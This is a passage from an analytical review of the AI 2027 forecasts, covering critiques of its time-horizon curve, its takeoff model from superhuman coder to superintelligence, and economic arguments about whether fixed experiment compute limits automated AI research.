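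The complaint about the published graph is harder to dismiss. The AI 2027 website plotted METR's data with a steep curve reaching a superhuman coder in March 2027. Alexander and Kokotajlo later shared versions of the graph and noted that new AI systems landed on the curve, though Kokotajlo added that it was far too early to draw conclusions. titotal showed that the curve did not come from the forecasting model. The caption described each doubling as 15 per cent easier than the last, whereas the model used 10 per cent, and the graph put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15.

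The AI Futures Project apologised and said it had drawn a simplified curve because it ran out of time. It then found another error, so the graph did not even follow the 15 per cent rule. It argued that the mistake had understated its case. The graph showed higher horizons for 2025 than the model's typical path to the same date, it said, so the new systems beat the graph by less than they would have beaten the model. That may be true, but readers had no way to know that the graph differed from the forecast. The criticism stands, though correcting the graph doesn't change the forecast.

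### Several curves through the same data

titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's trend, which had only 11 data points at the time. Each curve had three parameters, and the two matched the past data about equally well. One used the same kind of formula as AI 2027 and became infinite by 2030, while the other implied a horizon of only a few months at that date.

titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend with a plausible story about which data points to trust, without endorsing any of them. The table gives the dates when they reach the horizons that Jurkovic and Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need.

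| Assumption about future growth | Jurkovic (1.5 months) | Lifland (10 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve, with research speed-ups | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Exponential at the faster pace since 2024 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gentle acceleration fitted to all the data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Exponential at METR's long-run pace | 2031 | 2035 |
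| Growth levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

Neither Mowshowitz nor the AI Futures Project disputed this. Mowshowitz thought the forecast, if anything, understated the uncertainty. The project said the past data were not strong evidence for or against superexponential growth. This is the most important of titotal's points that held up, because it means the forecasters chose the weights on the two curves by judgement and could not have derived them from METR's data.

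### What the corrections changed

The AI Futures Project paid two critics, titotal and Peter Johnson, $500 each. The changes they prompted, along with a few of the project's own improvements, moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder under the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 per cent.

titotal drew a broader conclusion, that people should not base life decisions on a model with so little theory or data behind it, and declined to offer an alternative forecast. The AI Futures Project answered that such decisions depend on a forecast anyway. Someone who starts law school without considering AI is in effect assuming that it will not transform legal work for a long time. Mowshowitz sided with the project and thought titotal was holding the forecast to the standards of physics. In his view,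 the criticisms changed the likely dates but not the basic picture.

The law school example is a good reason to make and publish a rough forecast. But a simulation with thousands of runs can easily look like a measurement, and in December 2025 the forecasters added a disclaimer that their simulation relied substantially on intuition.

### What later measurements show

By December 2025 the forecasters had raised their median doubling time from 4.5 months to between 5.5 and 6 months. One of the few new data points was OpenAI's GPT-5, which was released in August 2025 and had a horizon of 26 minutes at 80 per cent success.

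Even this one result is ambiguous. Measured from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it implies a doubling time of about seven months. Measured from the forecast's publication at the start of April, it implies a little over five. (The AI Futures Project gives about four, but it counts 3.2 months between 1 April and 7 August, which are 4.2 months apart.)

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) then reported much faster growth. Horizons at 50 per cent success had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), METR corrected its method, lowering its estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

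Later estimates of the doubling time are close to four months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, gave 4.2 months for METR's 80 per cent horizon in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead gave 4 to 4.5 months in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gave roughly four months.

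The faster growth since 2024 looks less likely to be temporary than it did when titotal was writing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about one hour at 50 per cent success, and Claude Opus 4.6, released a year later, had one of about 12 hours. Doubling every seven months would have raised the horizon to only 3.3 hours.

Fast growth is not evidence that each doubling is shorter than the last. With a first doubling of 4.5 months and no research speed-up, a one-hour time horizon grows to 6.3 hours after a year on the exponential curve and 7.7 hours on the superexponential one. The measured value is above both, and the two predictions are too close together to tell which curve is right from data this noisy.

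The curves separate clearly only at longer horizons, where METR's measurements become unreliable. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned against relying on time horizons above 16 hours measured with its current tasks, and it could say only that the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. No task in the original set took people longer than about 30 hours.

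METR found that 80 per cent horizons are about a fifth as long as 50 per cent ones, so the 16-hour limit corresponds to roughly three hours at the 80 per cent level, which AI 2027 used. Starting from 15 minutes, the superexponential curve reaches three hours after about 14.5 months and the exponential after about 16.6. Two years after the start, the superexponential curve would be at 38 hours and the exponential at 10, but METR would need much longer tasks to measure that difference.

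### Why a steeper trend has several possible causes

Even perfect measurements of time horizons would not show the cause of any acceleration, because the speed at which horizons double depends on both how fast effective compute grows and how much more of it each doubling requires. A graph of horizons against dates shows only the combined effect of these two factors.

Suppose the doubling time falls from seven months to four, so that horizons grow 1.75 times as fast. Any of the following would be enough on its own, if compute and better algorithms each contributed half of AI progress beforehand:

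- Longer tasks became easier to reach, so that each doubling needs 43 per cent less progress than before. Under AI 2027's 10 per cent rule, this would take between five and six doublings.
- Companies spent more, and training compute grew 2.5 times as fast on a logarithmic scale.
- AI sped up research, and algorithmic progress became 2.5 times as fast.

AI tools are unlikely to explain much of the speed-up that began in 2024, since even the top of Jurkovic's range for their effect in that period was much smaller than the speed-up. They could explain more of what has happened since. Companies also began training AI specifically for long tasks, which may have raised horizons faster for a while without making later doublings easier.

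Each cause affects the forecast differently. Growth that comes from spending slows when companies can no longer increase their budgets as quickly. If longer tasks are easier to reach, horizons would keep accelerating even with steady spending and no help from AI. If AI is speeding up research, the future pace depends on how strong the feedback loop is.

To tell these apart, forecasters would have to compare horizons with effective compute instead of dates, and measure separately how much AI speeds up research. The AI Futures Project defines its superexponential curve in terms of effective compute for this reason. titotal suspected that the forecast might still count some acceleration twice, once in the shape of the curve and once in the research speed-up. Mowshowitz concluded that it did not, because the two effects are distinct in principle. But a forecaster who estimates the curve's shape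 from past dates alone would count some acceleration twice if AI had already been speeding up the research.

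## AI 2027's forecast from superhuman coder to superintelligence

In AI 2027's takeoff forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the leading company has a superhuman coder in March 2027, as in the scenario, and estimate how long it would then take to build a superintelligence. Their median estimate is about a year. They also estimate that human researchers working without AI would need more than a century, so the forecast depends heavily on how much AI speeds up the work.

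The forecast holds the company's computing power fixed from March 2027, which leaves better software as the only source of progress. Three milestones follow the superhuman coder:

- A superhuman AI researcher does the best human AI researcher's whole job. It works 30 times as fast, and the company can run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers.
- A superintelligent AI researcher is better than the company's best researcher by twice the gap between its best and its median researcher. If the best is three times as good as the median, this AI is nine times as good as the best.
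- An artificial superintelligence has a similar lead over the best human professional at every cognitive task, with the gap measured across a whole profession instead of one company.

### How a century of research fits into a year

For each step between milestones, Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimate how long the company's researchers would need with the same chips, no new colleagues and no help from the new AI. They then divide this "human-only" time by the progress multiplier, which rises during the step.

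Lifland explained on AXRP why dividing the human-only time by the multiplier is valid even though discoveries get harder to find as software improves. The multiplier compares AI with humans at the same stage of research, and the human-only time already accounts for the growing difficulty. The original coding forecast did not account for it.

| Step | Human-only time (80% interval) | Multiplier, start to end | Calendar time (80% interval) |
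|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of 0 | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years (0 to 0.95) |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years (0.04 to 56) |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years (0.01 to over 100) |

Within each step the multiplier grows exponentially with the share of the human-only work completed. If the human-only time is H and the multiplier goes from m₀ to m₁, the calendar time is:

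T = H × (1/m₀ − 1/m₁) / ln(m₁/m₀)

For the first step, this gives 4 × 0.16 / 1.61, or 0.40 years. The simulation's 0.3 is lower because it includes the 15 per cent chance that the step takes no time. The second step takes 0.30 years and the third 0.16. In total, the three steps take a little over ten months, compared with 118 years if humans did the research alone.

The simulation's median date for superintelligence is April 2028, 13 months after the superhuman coder, because the medians of skewed distributions do not generally sum to the median of the total. The story's date is December 2027 because the forecasters kept adjusting their estimates after they had settled the story's timeline.

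The next table keeps the same human-only times but stops the multiplier from rising beyond a given level.

| Highest multiplier | Time from superhuman coder to superintelligence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 24 years |
| 25 | 5 years |
| 250 | 1.1 years |
| 2,000 | 0.9 years |

The forecast would be nearly the same without the multiplier of 2,000, but a takeoff of about a year requires research to run far more than 25 times as fast as humans could do it.

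### How long humans alone would need

The four-year estimate for the first step combines several cases. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15 per cent chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, because people are bad at guessing which skills will be hardest for AI. They give a 25 per cent chance that the AI lacks some skills but can learn them from new training exercises, such as predicting the result of an experiment before it runs. Humans could build those exercises in about two years.

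In another 30 per cent of cases, that training would need more compute than the company has, so its algorithms must first become more efficient. In the last 30 per cent, the obstacle is scientific, and researchers might have to invent a method that learns from much less data. The median time in both cases is about five years, with a range of two to 15.

The forecasters do not expect this step to take humans decades, partly because they assume a superhuman coder in 2027. They argue that most barriers that could stop AI from mastering research in that year would also have stopped it from mastering coding. The estimate therefore applies only to an early superhuman coder. If coding took until 2035 to automate, the remaining research skills could well take longer too.

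For the second step, the forecast assumes that each doubling of cumulative research multiplies the value of the AI's labour by the same factor. The forecasters guess that humans would need ten years of research at 2025 levels of effort to build an AI that matches the company's median researcher, and five more years to match its best researcher, so cumulative research grows by a factor of 1.5 between the two.

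A superintelligent AI researcher is twice that distance further on, so the total must grow by a factor of 1.5 two more times, from 15 years to about 34, which takes 19 years. Almost all the uncertainty in the second step comes from the five-year guess, which has an 80 per cent range of one to 25 years.

| Human-only years from median to best researcher | Human-only years from best to superintelligent researcher | Implied return to research (r) |
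|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 17 |
| 5 | 19 | 4 |
| 10 | 60 | 2.3 |
| 25 | 394 | 1.3 |

Lifland extrapolated further for the third step. He explained in the comments on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a critique of the forecast, that he had split the step into two parts. He estimated that surpassing a whole field instead of one company takes about three-quarters as many doublings of research as the second step. Extending that ability from AI research to every cognitive task takes about half as many as the second step. He then raised the total from 1.25 to 1.5 times the second step because he expected returns to worsen.

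With the central values, the third step would take humans about 80 years, and the full simulation gives a median of 95 years. The top of its range is a million years, which Kokotajlo and Lifland think is probably too high.

A commenter on the critique thought the forecasters had said too little about how an AI that excels at AI research would come to excel at everything. One of them replied that the ability to carry out long and varied projects should transfer to other fields, and that an AI able to learn from very little data could pick up the specialist knowledge quickly. He agreed that the team had not justified this thoroughly, because it had not got round to it.

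### The return to research of 4

The third column of the table comes from the size of the gap in research skill. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that going from median researchers to the best ones makes progress about five times as fast, which is 2.3 doublings. If crossing that gap takes a 1.5-fold increase in cumulative research, or 0.58 doublings, r is about 4.

The AI 2027 forecasters report that Davidson's best guess was 2 in 2022 and 1.2 in his later work. The median starting value in Davidson and Houlden's simulations is also 1.2. The forecasters say they disagree with Davidson mostly because their intuitions about new capabilities differ.

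Davidson mainly measures how much less compute new algorithms need to match old results. Kokotajlo and Lifland also want to measure how much more compute the old algorithms would need to match new results. The two measures can differ greatly. If a new algorithm gets the old result with a tenth of the compute, but the old algorithm would need 1,000 times as much compute to get the new result, then progress in doublings is three times as large by the second measure, and so is r.

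In some cases no amount of compute would be enough. The AI 2027 forecast gives the example of Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, who could study for billions of years and still lose to the best chess programs. Davidson doubles r to allow for new capabilities, but according to the forecast this is too small an increase.

Efficiency alone does understate progress, but that doesn't imply any particular value of r. If an older method could never match a newer one, measuring progress by what the older method would need to catch up gives an infinite r, which is useless in a forecast. Forethought avoids this by counting a new ability only by how much it helps AI research. Its final range for r was 0.5 to 2.

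The figure of 4 comes from the five-year guess and a survey about researchers' skill, so it was not measured either. For r to be below 1, humans would need more than 40 years to get from an AI that matches a company's median researcher to one that matches its best. The forecast's distribution gives this only about a 5 per cent chance. A reader who finds 40 years plausible has reason to reject the forecast at this step.

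### Speed-ups from coding and from research

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a superhuman coder makes the coding part of research about 100 times as fast but research as a whole only 5 times as fast, because researchers still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to do next.

Much of the gain comes from using scarce chips better. At present, a team that got all of a company's compute instead of a fifth of it would work perhaps 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote code. With almost instant coding, the team could work nearly five times as fast. The company could then give all its chips to its best project for a while.

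The forecasters guessed a range for each such gain and multiplied the ranges together. They did the same for the further gains from a superhuman AI researcher.

| Source of the gain | Superhuman coder | Further gain from superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrating compute on the best projects | 1.5 to 3 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Running smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Catching errors and stopping experiments early | 1.2 to 2 | 1.5 to 3 |
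| Running more elaborate experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Better research taste from more thinking | Not included | 2 to 8 |
| Better research taste from better researchers | Not included | 1.5 to 5 |
| Blind spots shared by identical copies | 0.8 to 1 | 0.3 to 1 |
| Resulting multiplier | 5.8 | 417 |

The AI 2027 forecast rounds 5.8 down to 5 and sets 417 aside because it "feels too high". It acknowledges that the 417 figure also casts doubt on the 5.8, since both come from the same kind of calculation.

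Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) provides some evidence of how far such calculations overshoot. Five current or former researchers at leading AI companies estimated the overall speed-up from automation, and most also estimated several separate gains. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, multiplying the separate gains gives an average speed-up of about 14x, while the direct estimates average about 5x.

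If the 5.8 is too high by the same proportion, the superhuman coder's multiplier is about 2. The first step would then take 0.73 years instead of 0.40, a delay of only four months. The forecast therefore does not depend much on this number.

### Where the multiplier of 25 comes from

For the superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland used two other methods. One starts from the assumption that everyone at the company thinks 30 times as fast. For each day of work they experienced, they would have only a thirtieth of the usual compute, so the calculation depends on how much a shortage of compute slows research.

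In an informal Slack poll, AI safety researchers estimated how fast they would progress with a tenth of their compute. The six data points, two from the same person, ranged from 0.2 to 1 times the normal pace, with a median of 0.6. The forecasters lowered this to 0.4 because leading AI companies do more compute-intensive work than the people in the poll. They extrapolated to 0.22 for a thirtieth of the compute, and 30 times 0.22 is about 7.

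The calculation then makes three more adjustments:

- Having 30 times as many researchers triples the pace. This is a guess, based on a list of things the extra researchers could do, such as watching experiments as they run.
- Raising everyone to the level of the best researcher multiplies it by 2.5. The forecasters' survey of eight people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had given a median factor of 6.25 for going from all-median to all-best staff, but real companies already employ a mixture, so the forecast uses the square root.
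- Relying on near-identical copies multiplies it by somewhere between 0.25 and 0.95, which is a "wild guess".

The result is 26, with a 90 per cent range of 8 to 139. The extrapolation has a small error, because a pace of 0.4 with a tenth of the compute implies 0.26 with a thirtieth, not 0.22. Correcting it raises the result to about 29.

The choice of 0.4 has a larger effect. The same calculation gives a multiplier of about 52 with the poll's median of 0.6, and about 10 with its lowest answer, 0.2. The reason for lowering the median is sensible, but nobody polled did the kind of work in question.

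The remaining method uses Forethought's interviews from March 2024. Interviewees imagined each employee replaced by 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Their answers varied widely. One expected ten years of progress to take four or five years, while another expected 60 years of progress to take three. Most said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run.

Kokotajlo and Lifland took 5 as the interviewees' typical answer. They doubled it because the interviewees were estimating overall AI progress, about half of which comes from compute. They then multiplied by 2.5 because every copy would now match the best researcher. Their resulting estimate is 24, with a 90 per cent range of 5 to 112.

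AI 2027 describes the close agreement between its two methods as surprising, but both include the factor of 2.5 from the same survey of eight of the forecasters' friends. Without that factor, each method gives a multiplier of about 10, so the independent evidence supports 10 better than it supports 25.

Forethought's sample is also biased, since it came from existing professional contacts. Forethought thinks it best represents researchers who expect fairly fast progress. One of the five researchers expected the speed-up to fade, estimating that three years of progress would take about four months, a tenfold speed-up, but ten years would take three or four years. This could be partly because compute grows less in a shorter period. The estimate is a reason for caution about AI 2027's forecast, in which the multiplier keeps rising through another 114 human-only years on fixed hardware.

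### Research taste beyond the best humans

The two highest multipliers depend on research taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked the eight people in their survey about taste separately from engineering skill. The median answer was that the best researchers would make progress 3.25 times as fast as the median ones.

A superintelligent AI researcher is two such gaps above the best human. Squaring 3.25 gives roughly 10, which raises the multiplier from 25 to 250. The same reasoning would multiply it by almost 18 more at superintelligence, but the forecasters reduced that factor to 8 because they expected returns to worsen by then. This gives a multiplier of 2,000.

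The forecast assumes that research taste can improve far beyond the human range. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the best possible AI could make at least 1,000 times as much progress as top humans just by choosing better experiments. They see no sign that researchers' ability levels off near the top. They argue that the median researcher at a leading company already has at least three times the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide, and that the company's best researchers have about three times the taste of its median researcher.

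AI 2027 then applies a loose version of Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something that has lasted a long time will probably last a long time more. By the same reasoning, if the spread of known ability is wide, the unexplored range above it is probably wide too. AI 2027 speculates that a population a thousand or a million times larger would include someone with about ten times the taste of today's best researcher, and AI designs could vary much more than human brains do.

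It would be a strange coincidence if the best living researcher were also the best possible one, so there is probably some room for improvement. But this does not show that there is room for a factor of ten, let alone 1,000, and eight people's impressions of their colleagues provide very little evidence about minds that do not exist. The forecasters call the argument highly speculative and compare themselves to a caveman who wades into the sea and wonders how deep it gets miles from shore.

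Forethought's interviewees disagreed about this too. One argued that many people already choose experiments well and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone can get. Another thought a small share of experiments provides most of the value, so choosing better ones could help enormously. If the first interviewee is right, AI might reach the level of the best researchers and then improve slowly, with a multiplier closer to 25 than to 250.

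### The objection from Amdahl's law

According to Amdahl's law, a principle from computer engineering, the slow parts of a process limit how much the whole can speed up. If a tenth of the work stays at its old speed, the whole can go at most ten times as fast. A multiplier of 25 is possible only if at most 4 per cent of the work stays at human speed, and a multiplier of 2,000 only if at most 0.05 per cent does.

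*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* argues that some of the work of AI research will surely resist automation. Besides running experiments, AI companies collect and clean data, design tests, manage training runs and check for safety problems. Suppose research involves 200 activities and AI hardly helps with ten of them. If those ten make up 1 per cent of the work, the multiplier cannot exceed about 100, however good the AI is at everything else.

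AI 2027 had already addressed a simpler version of this objection. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that AI can change which work people do as well as how fast they do it. If running experiments takes half of researchers' time and never speeds up, progress can still more than double if AI picks much better experiments. The critic accepted that this could offset some bottlenecks but doubted it could offset them all.

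A commenter named Ryan gave a better reply, based on the definition of a superhuman AI researcher, which has to do the best human researcher's whole job 30 times as fast. If it still couldn't do an important part of the job, the company would not have reached the milestone. Once it has, no essential cognitive work is left at human speed, so Amdahl's law cannot explain a low multiplier.

The critic conceded that he had misread the milestone as something much narrower. In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, he wrote that he still found such high speed-ups hard to accept, but that his intuition could be wrong.

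The definition moves the difficulty into the human-only time for the first step, because an AI with no important weaknesses takes longer to build. The critic considered the forecast's range of 1.5 to 10 years unreasonably short for building such an AI. With the forecast's multipliers, every extra ten human-only years in the first step adds about one calendar year, so even a large underestimate would only delay takeoff.

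Ryan thought the serious constraint was compute, because no amount of intelligence makes a given experiment run faster on the same chips. A high multiplier then requires AI to learn far more from each experiment, which returns the argument to research taste. He suspected that the forecast's multipliers were too high and its human-only times somewhat too long. On balance he expected a somewhat slower takeoff, with a substantial chance of a much slower one. (Economists have tried to measure how tightly compute limits research, with conflicting results.)

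Physical work is another exception. A different commenter pointed out that large training runs need technicians to replace failed parts, which a superhuman AI researcher could not do without a body.

### FutureSearch's slower forecast and the missing uncertainty

Professional forecasters from FutureSearch, who had also contributed to the coding forecast, expected a slower takeoff. Four of them estimated the first step and three estimated the second. The table compares their medians with those of Kokotajlo and Lifland.

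| | Kokotajlo and Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time, first step | 0.3 years | 0.55 years |
| Calendar time, second step | 0.3 years | 1 year |
| Human-only time, second step | 19 years | 11.5 years |

FutureSearch's forecasters gave a shorter estimate than Kokotajlo and Lifland for humans crossing the second gap alone, but one more than three times as long for crossing it with AI, so they must have expected AI to help much less. Dividing the human-only median by the calendar median gives a rough average multiplier of 12 for FutureSearch and over 60 for Kokotajlo and Lifland. FutureSearch also gave far less weight to very slow outcomes, with an upper limit of 2.1 years for the second gap, compared with 56 years for Kokotajlo and Lifland.

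The main forecast's published intervals reflect only uncertainty about the human-only times, because Kokotajlo and Lifland lacked the time to model a range of multipliers and used fixed ones in the simulation. The Slack-poll method gives a range of 8 to 139 for the superhuman AI researcher's multiplier. If the later multipliers change in proportion, the three steps take roughly two years at 8 and four months at 139.

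That range is wide, but the human-only times vary far more. Lifland told AXRP that these times were the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard even to know what to ask people about them. Kokotajlo supplied some of the initial ideas, and Lifland extended them to the later milestones. The two did not estimate every number independently, and the forecast as a whole is closer to Kokotajlo's view than to Lifland's.

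The forecast also leaves out growth in compute, which would make takeoff faster, and makes no separate allowance for training time, which would make it slower. The third step lasts about two months, less time than companies now need to train one leading model. The scenario mostly avoids this problem by having the company keep improving the same AI instead of training new ones from scratch.

In the same interview, Lifland said his current median estimate was that superintelligence would arrive two years after an AI that can replace a company's human coders but need not be 30 times as fast. His 80th percentile was ten years or perhaps more.

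## Whether experiment compute limits automated research

In AI 2027's forecast, AI eventually does research 2,000 times as fast as humans could, on a stock of chips that doesn't grow. Sceptics such as Erdil and Barnett doubt that experiments could keep up. A company with a million AI researchers, each better than any human, might find that they spend most of their time waiting to run experiments on the same chips. Running the AI researchers also takes chips, which leaves fewer for experiments. The dispute is about how much a shortage of experiments can be offset by more and better thinking.

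### A formula with a ceiling

Economists describe trade-offs of this kind with a constant-elasticity formula. For AI research it is:

R = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

R is the research effort that enters the growth law, K is experiment compute, L is research labour (human or AI), γ is the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour.

This example sets K, L and R to 1 for a company today and gives labour and compute equal weights. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1, and with compute fixed the formula becomes R = 2/(1 + 1/L). Ten times as much labour raises research effort to 1.82, and a million times as much raises it to almost exactly 2. Research effort can't exceed 2, however much labour is added. The ceiling is γ^(1/ρ) for any σ below 1, and there is no ceiling when σ is 1 or above.

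| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 270 | 250,000 | None |

The second row uses the figure for American manufacturing that Erdil and Barnett borrowed for their argument.

A ceiling on research effort does more than cap the speed of progress. Ideas keep getting harder to find, so once extra labour stops helping, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes longer than the last. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what an explosion on fixed hardware would require:

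- If σ is below 1, β has to be negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. Humans alone could then set off an explosion, so Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.
- If σ is exactly 1, r × (1 − γ) has to exceed 1.
- If σ is above 1, the usual condition applies, and r has to exceed 1.

### What four companies' spending implies

Whitfill and Wu also made the first estimate of σ for leading AI companies, using data on DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023.

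They assumed that each company buys whatever mix of labour and compute produces its research most cheaply. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, companies buy more of it per employee, and the size of the shift gives the elasticity:

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

Here w is the wage and p is the price of compute. If that price halves relative to wages, compute per employee rises by 41 per cent when σ is 0.5 and quadruples when σ is 2.

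In the data, the ratio of compute to labour rose about sixfold each time the price of compute halved relative to wages. This gives an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. On this estimate, labour substitutes easily for compute, and a fixed supply of compute puts no ceiling on research output.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, because larger models may need larger experiments. It replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute it uses for training, with a constant to allow for learning from smaller runs. This version gives a σ of −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

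The two versions disagree because one uses the price of compute and the other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, yet it took a growing share of research spending. This happens when buyers can easily substitute the cheaper input for the more expensive one. But training runs grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. If experiments are the relevant input, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on something that was becoming more expensive, which suggests that they could not do without it.

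Controlling for the size of training runs completely changes the estimate, which should not happen if raw compute is the right input. This is a statistical reason to prefer the second version. But that version depends more on the weakest data. Whitfill and Wu had no historical data on research compute, so they assumed it was one-third of training compute for every company and year, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the equation fits the data almost perfectly.

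With only 27 observations, the results also depend on details of the method. The first estimate falls to 1.49 if the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 if compute prices are calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold, although the ceiling it implies is far off, at about 325 times today's research effort. The second estimate stays near or below zero in every check.

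### How companies divide their compute

Later figures show that the one-third assumption was rough. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared companies' total spending on R&D compute with the estimated cost of training the models they released.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
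| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest of the spending on R&D computing went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. By this count, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D computing as on final training runs. The report that Whitfill and Wu relied on probably counted much of this other computing as training. A wrong ratio would not bias their estimates if it stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

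These are shares of spending. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of computation, because they leave chips idle more often than final training runs do. MiniMax's figure is also uncertain, because about 40 per cent of its estimated training cost comes from one video model.

The split limits how much compute a company could free for experiments. If OpenAI had skipped every final training run in 2024, its budget for other R&D computing would have grown by only about 11 per cent. Taking chips away from customers would help more. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used roughly half of its compute in 2025 for R&D and half to run its products, so moving all of it to R&D would about double its research compute, but it could do this only once. Its total computing power grew about 17-fold over 2024 and 2025. Recent progress at leading companies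 therefore provides little evidence about research on a fixed stock of chips.

### A lower return even without a ceiling

Fixed compute can prevent an explosion even if σ is exactly 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates that compute makes up about two-thirds of OpenAI's research spending. In a competitive market, that share should equal γ, the weight on compute in the formula. If only labour grows, doubling it then has a third of the effect of doubling both labour and compute, so the effective return to research is r divided by three.

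They also calculated r for OpenAI. Since late 2022, its compute had grown about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while training efficiency in the field rose about threefold. Weighting compute at two-thirds gives an r of roughly 0.96, which falls by two-thirds, to 0.32, if hardware is fixed. Their central estimates for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models, based on counts of published papers, are all above 1, but the same reduction brings them all below 1.

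Eth and Davidson only halved r to allow for fixed hardware. If they had divided their range of 1 to 4 by three instead, it would have become 0.3 to 1.3, which would make an explosion much less likely. But OpenAI's researchers also use ideas from academia, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly. Counting that work would lower the estimated growth in research effort and raise r.

### Getting more from the same chips

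Davidson replied to the compute objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Economists' estimates of ρ for other industries run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which implies a ceiling on research speed of between roughly 2 and 100 times today's pace. He thinks a ceiling below 10 times is implausible because AI researchers have more ways to adapt than, for example, a washing-machine factory. They could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop failing ones early and optimise every part of the software.

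He also doubts that the industrial estimates apply so far outside the conditions that produced them. They usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Estimates over longer periods show easier substitution, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around a plentiful input. AI researchers who think very fast might reorganise in days or weeks.

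His most important reply is that researchers need experiments, rather than compute itself. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability and twice as many AI researchers. Both inputs double, so research effort doubles whatever σ is, and the condition for an explosion is again that r is above 1.

Better algorithms let researchers run more experiments on the same compute only if the experiments can stay at the same level of capability. If researchers have to test ideas on systems close to the frontier, better algorithms don't help, because the frontier systems use the same improvements and grow just as fast. Davidson answers that companies may be able to extrapolate from ever smaller runs. He adds that algorithmic progress did not slow down over the past decade, even though training runs grew faster than the total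 supply of AI chips, which left enough compute for far fewer near-frontier experiments at the end of the decade than at its start.

The historical point is good evidence against a σ near zero for near-frontier experiments, but weaker evidence about fixed hardware, because total experiment compute was growing quickly over the same period. The claim that the ceilings are implausibly low is a judgement informed by conversations with researchers, and Davidson acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

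He settled on a ρ between −0.2 and 0, or a σ between 0.83 and 1, and expected compute to matter little in the early stages. Even so, the table above shows that 1,000 times as much labour raises research effort only 10-fold at ρ = −0.2 and 32-fold at ρ = 0. He put the chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10 to 40 per cent, where an explosion means 100,000-fold growth in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware.

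### Gains that depend on scale

Whether small experiments can replace large ones depends partly on where past progress came from. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to reproduce that gain piece by piece.

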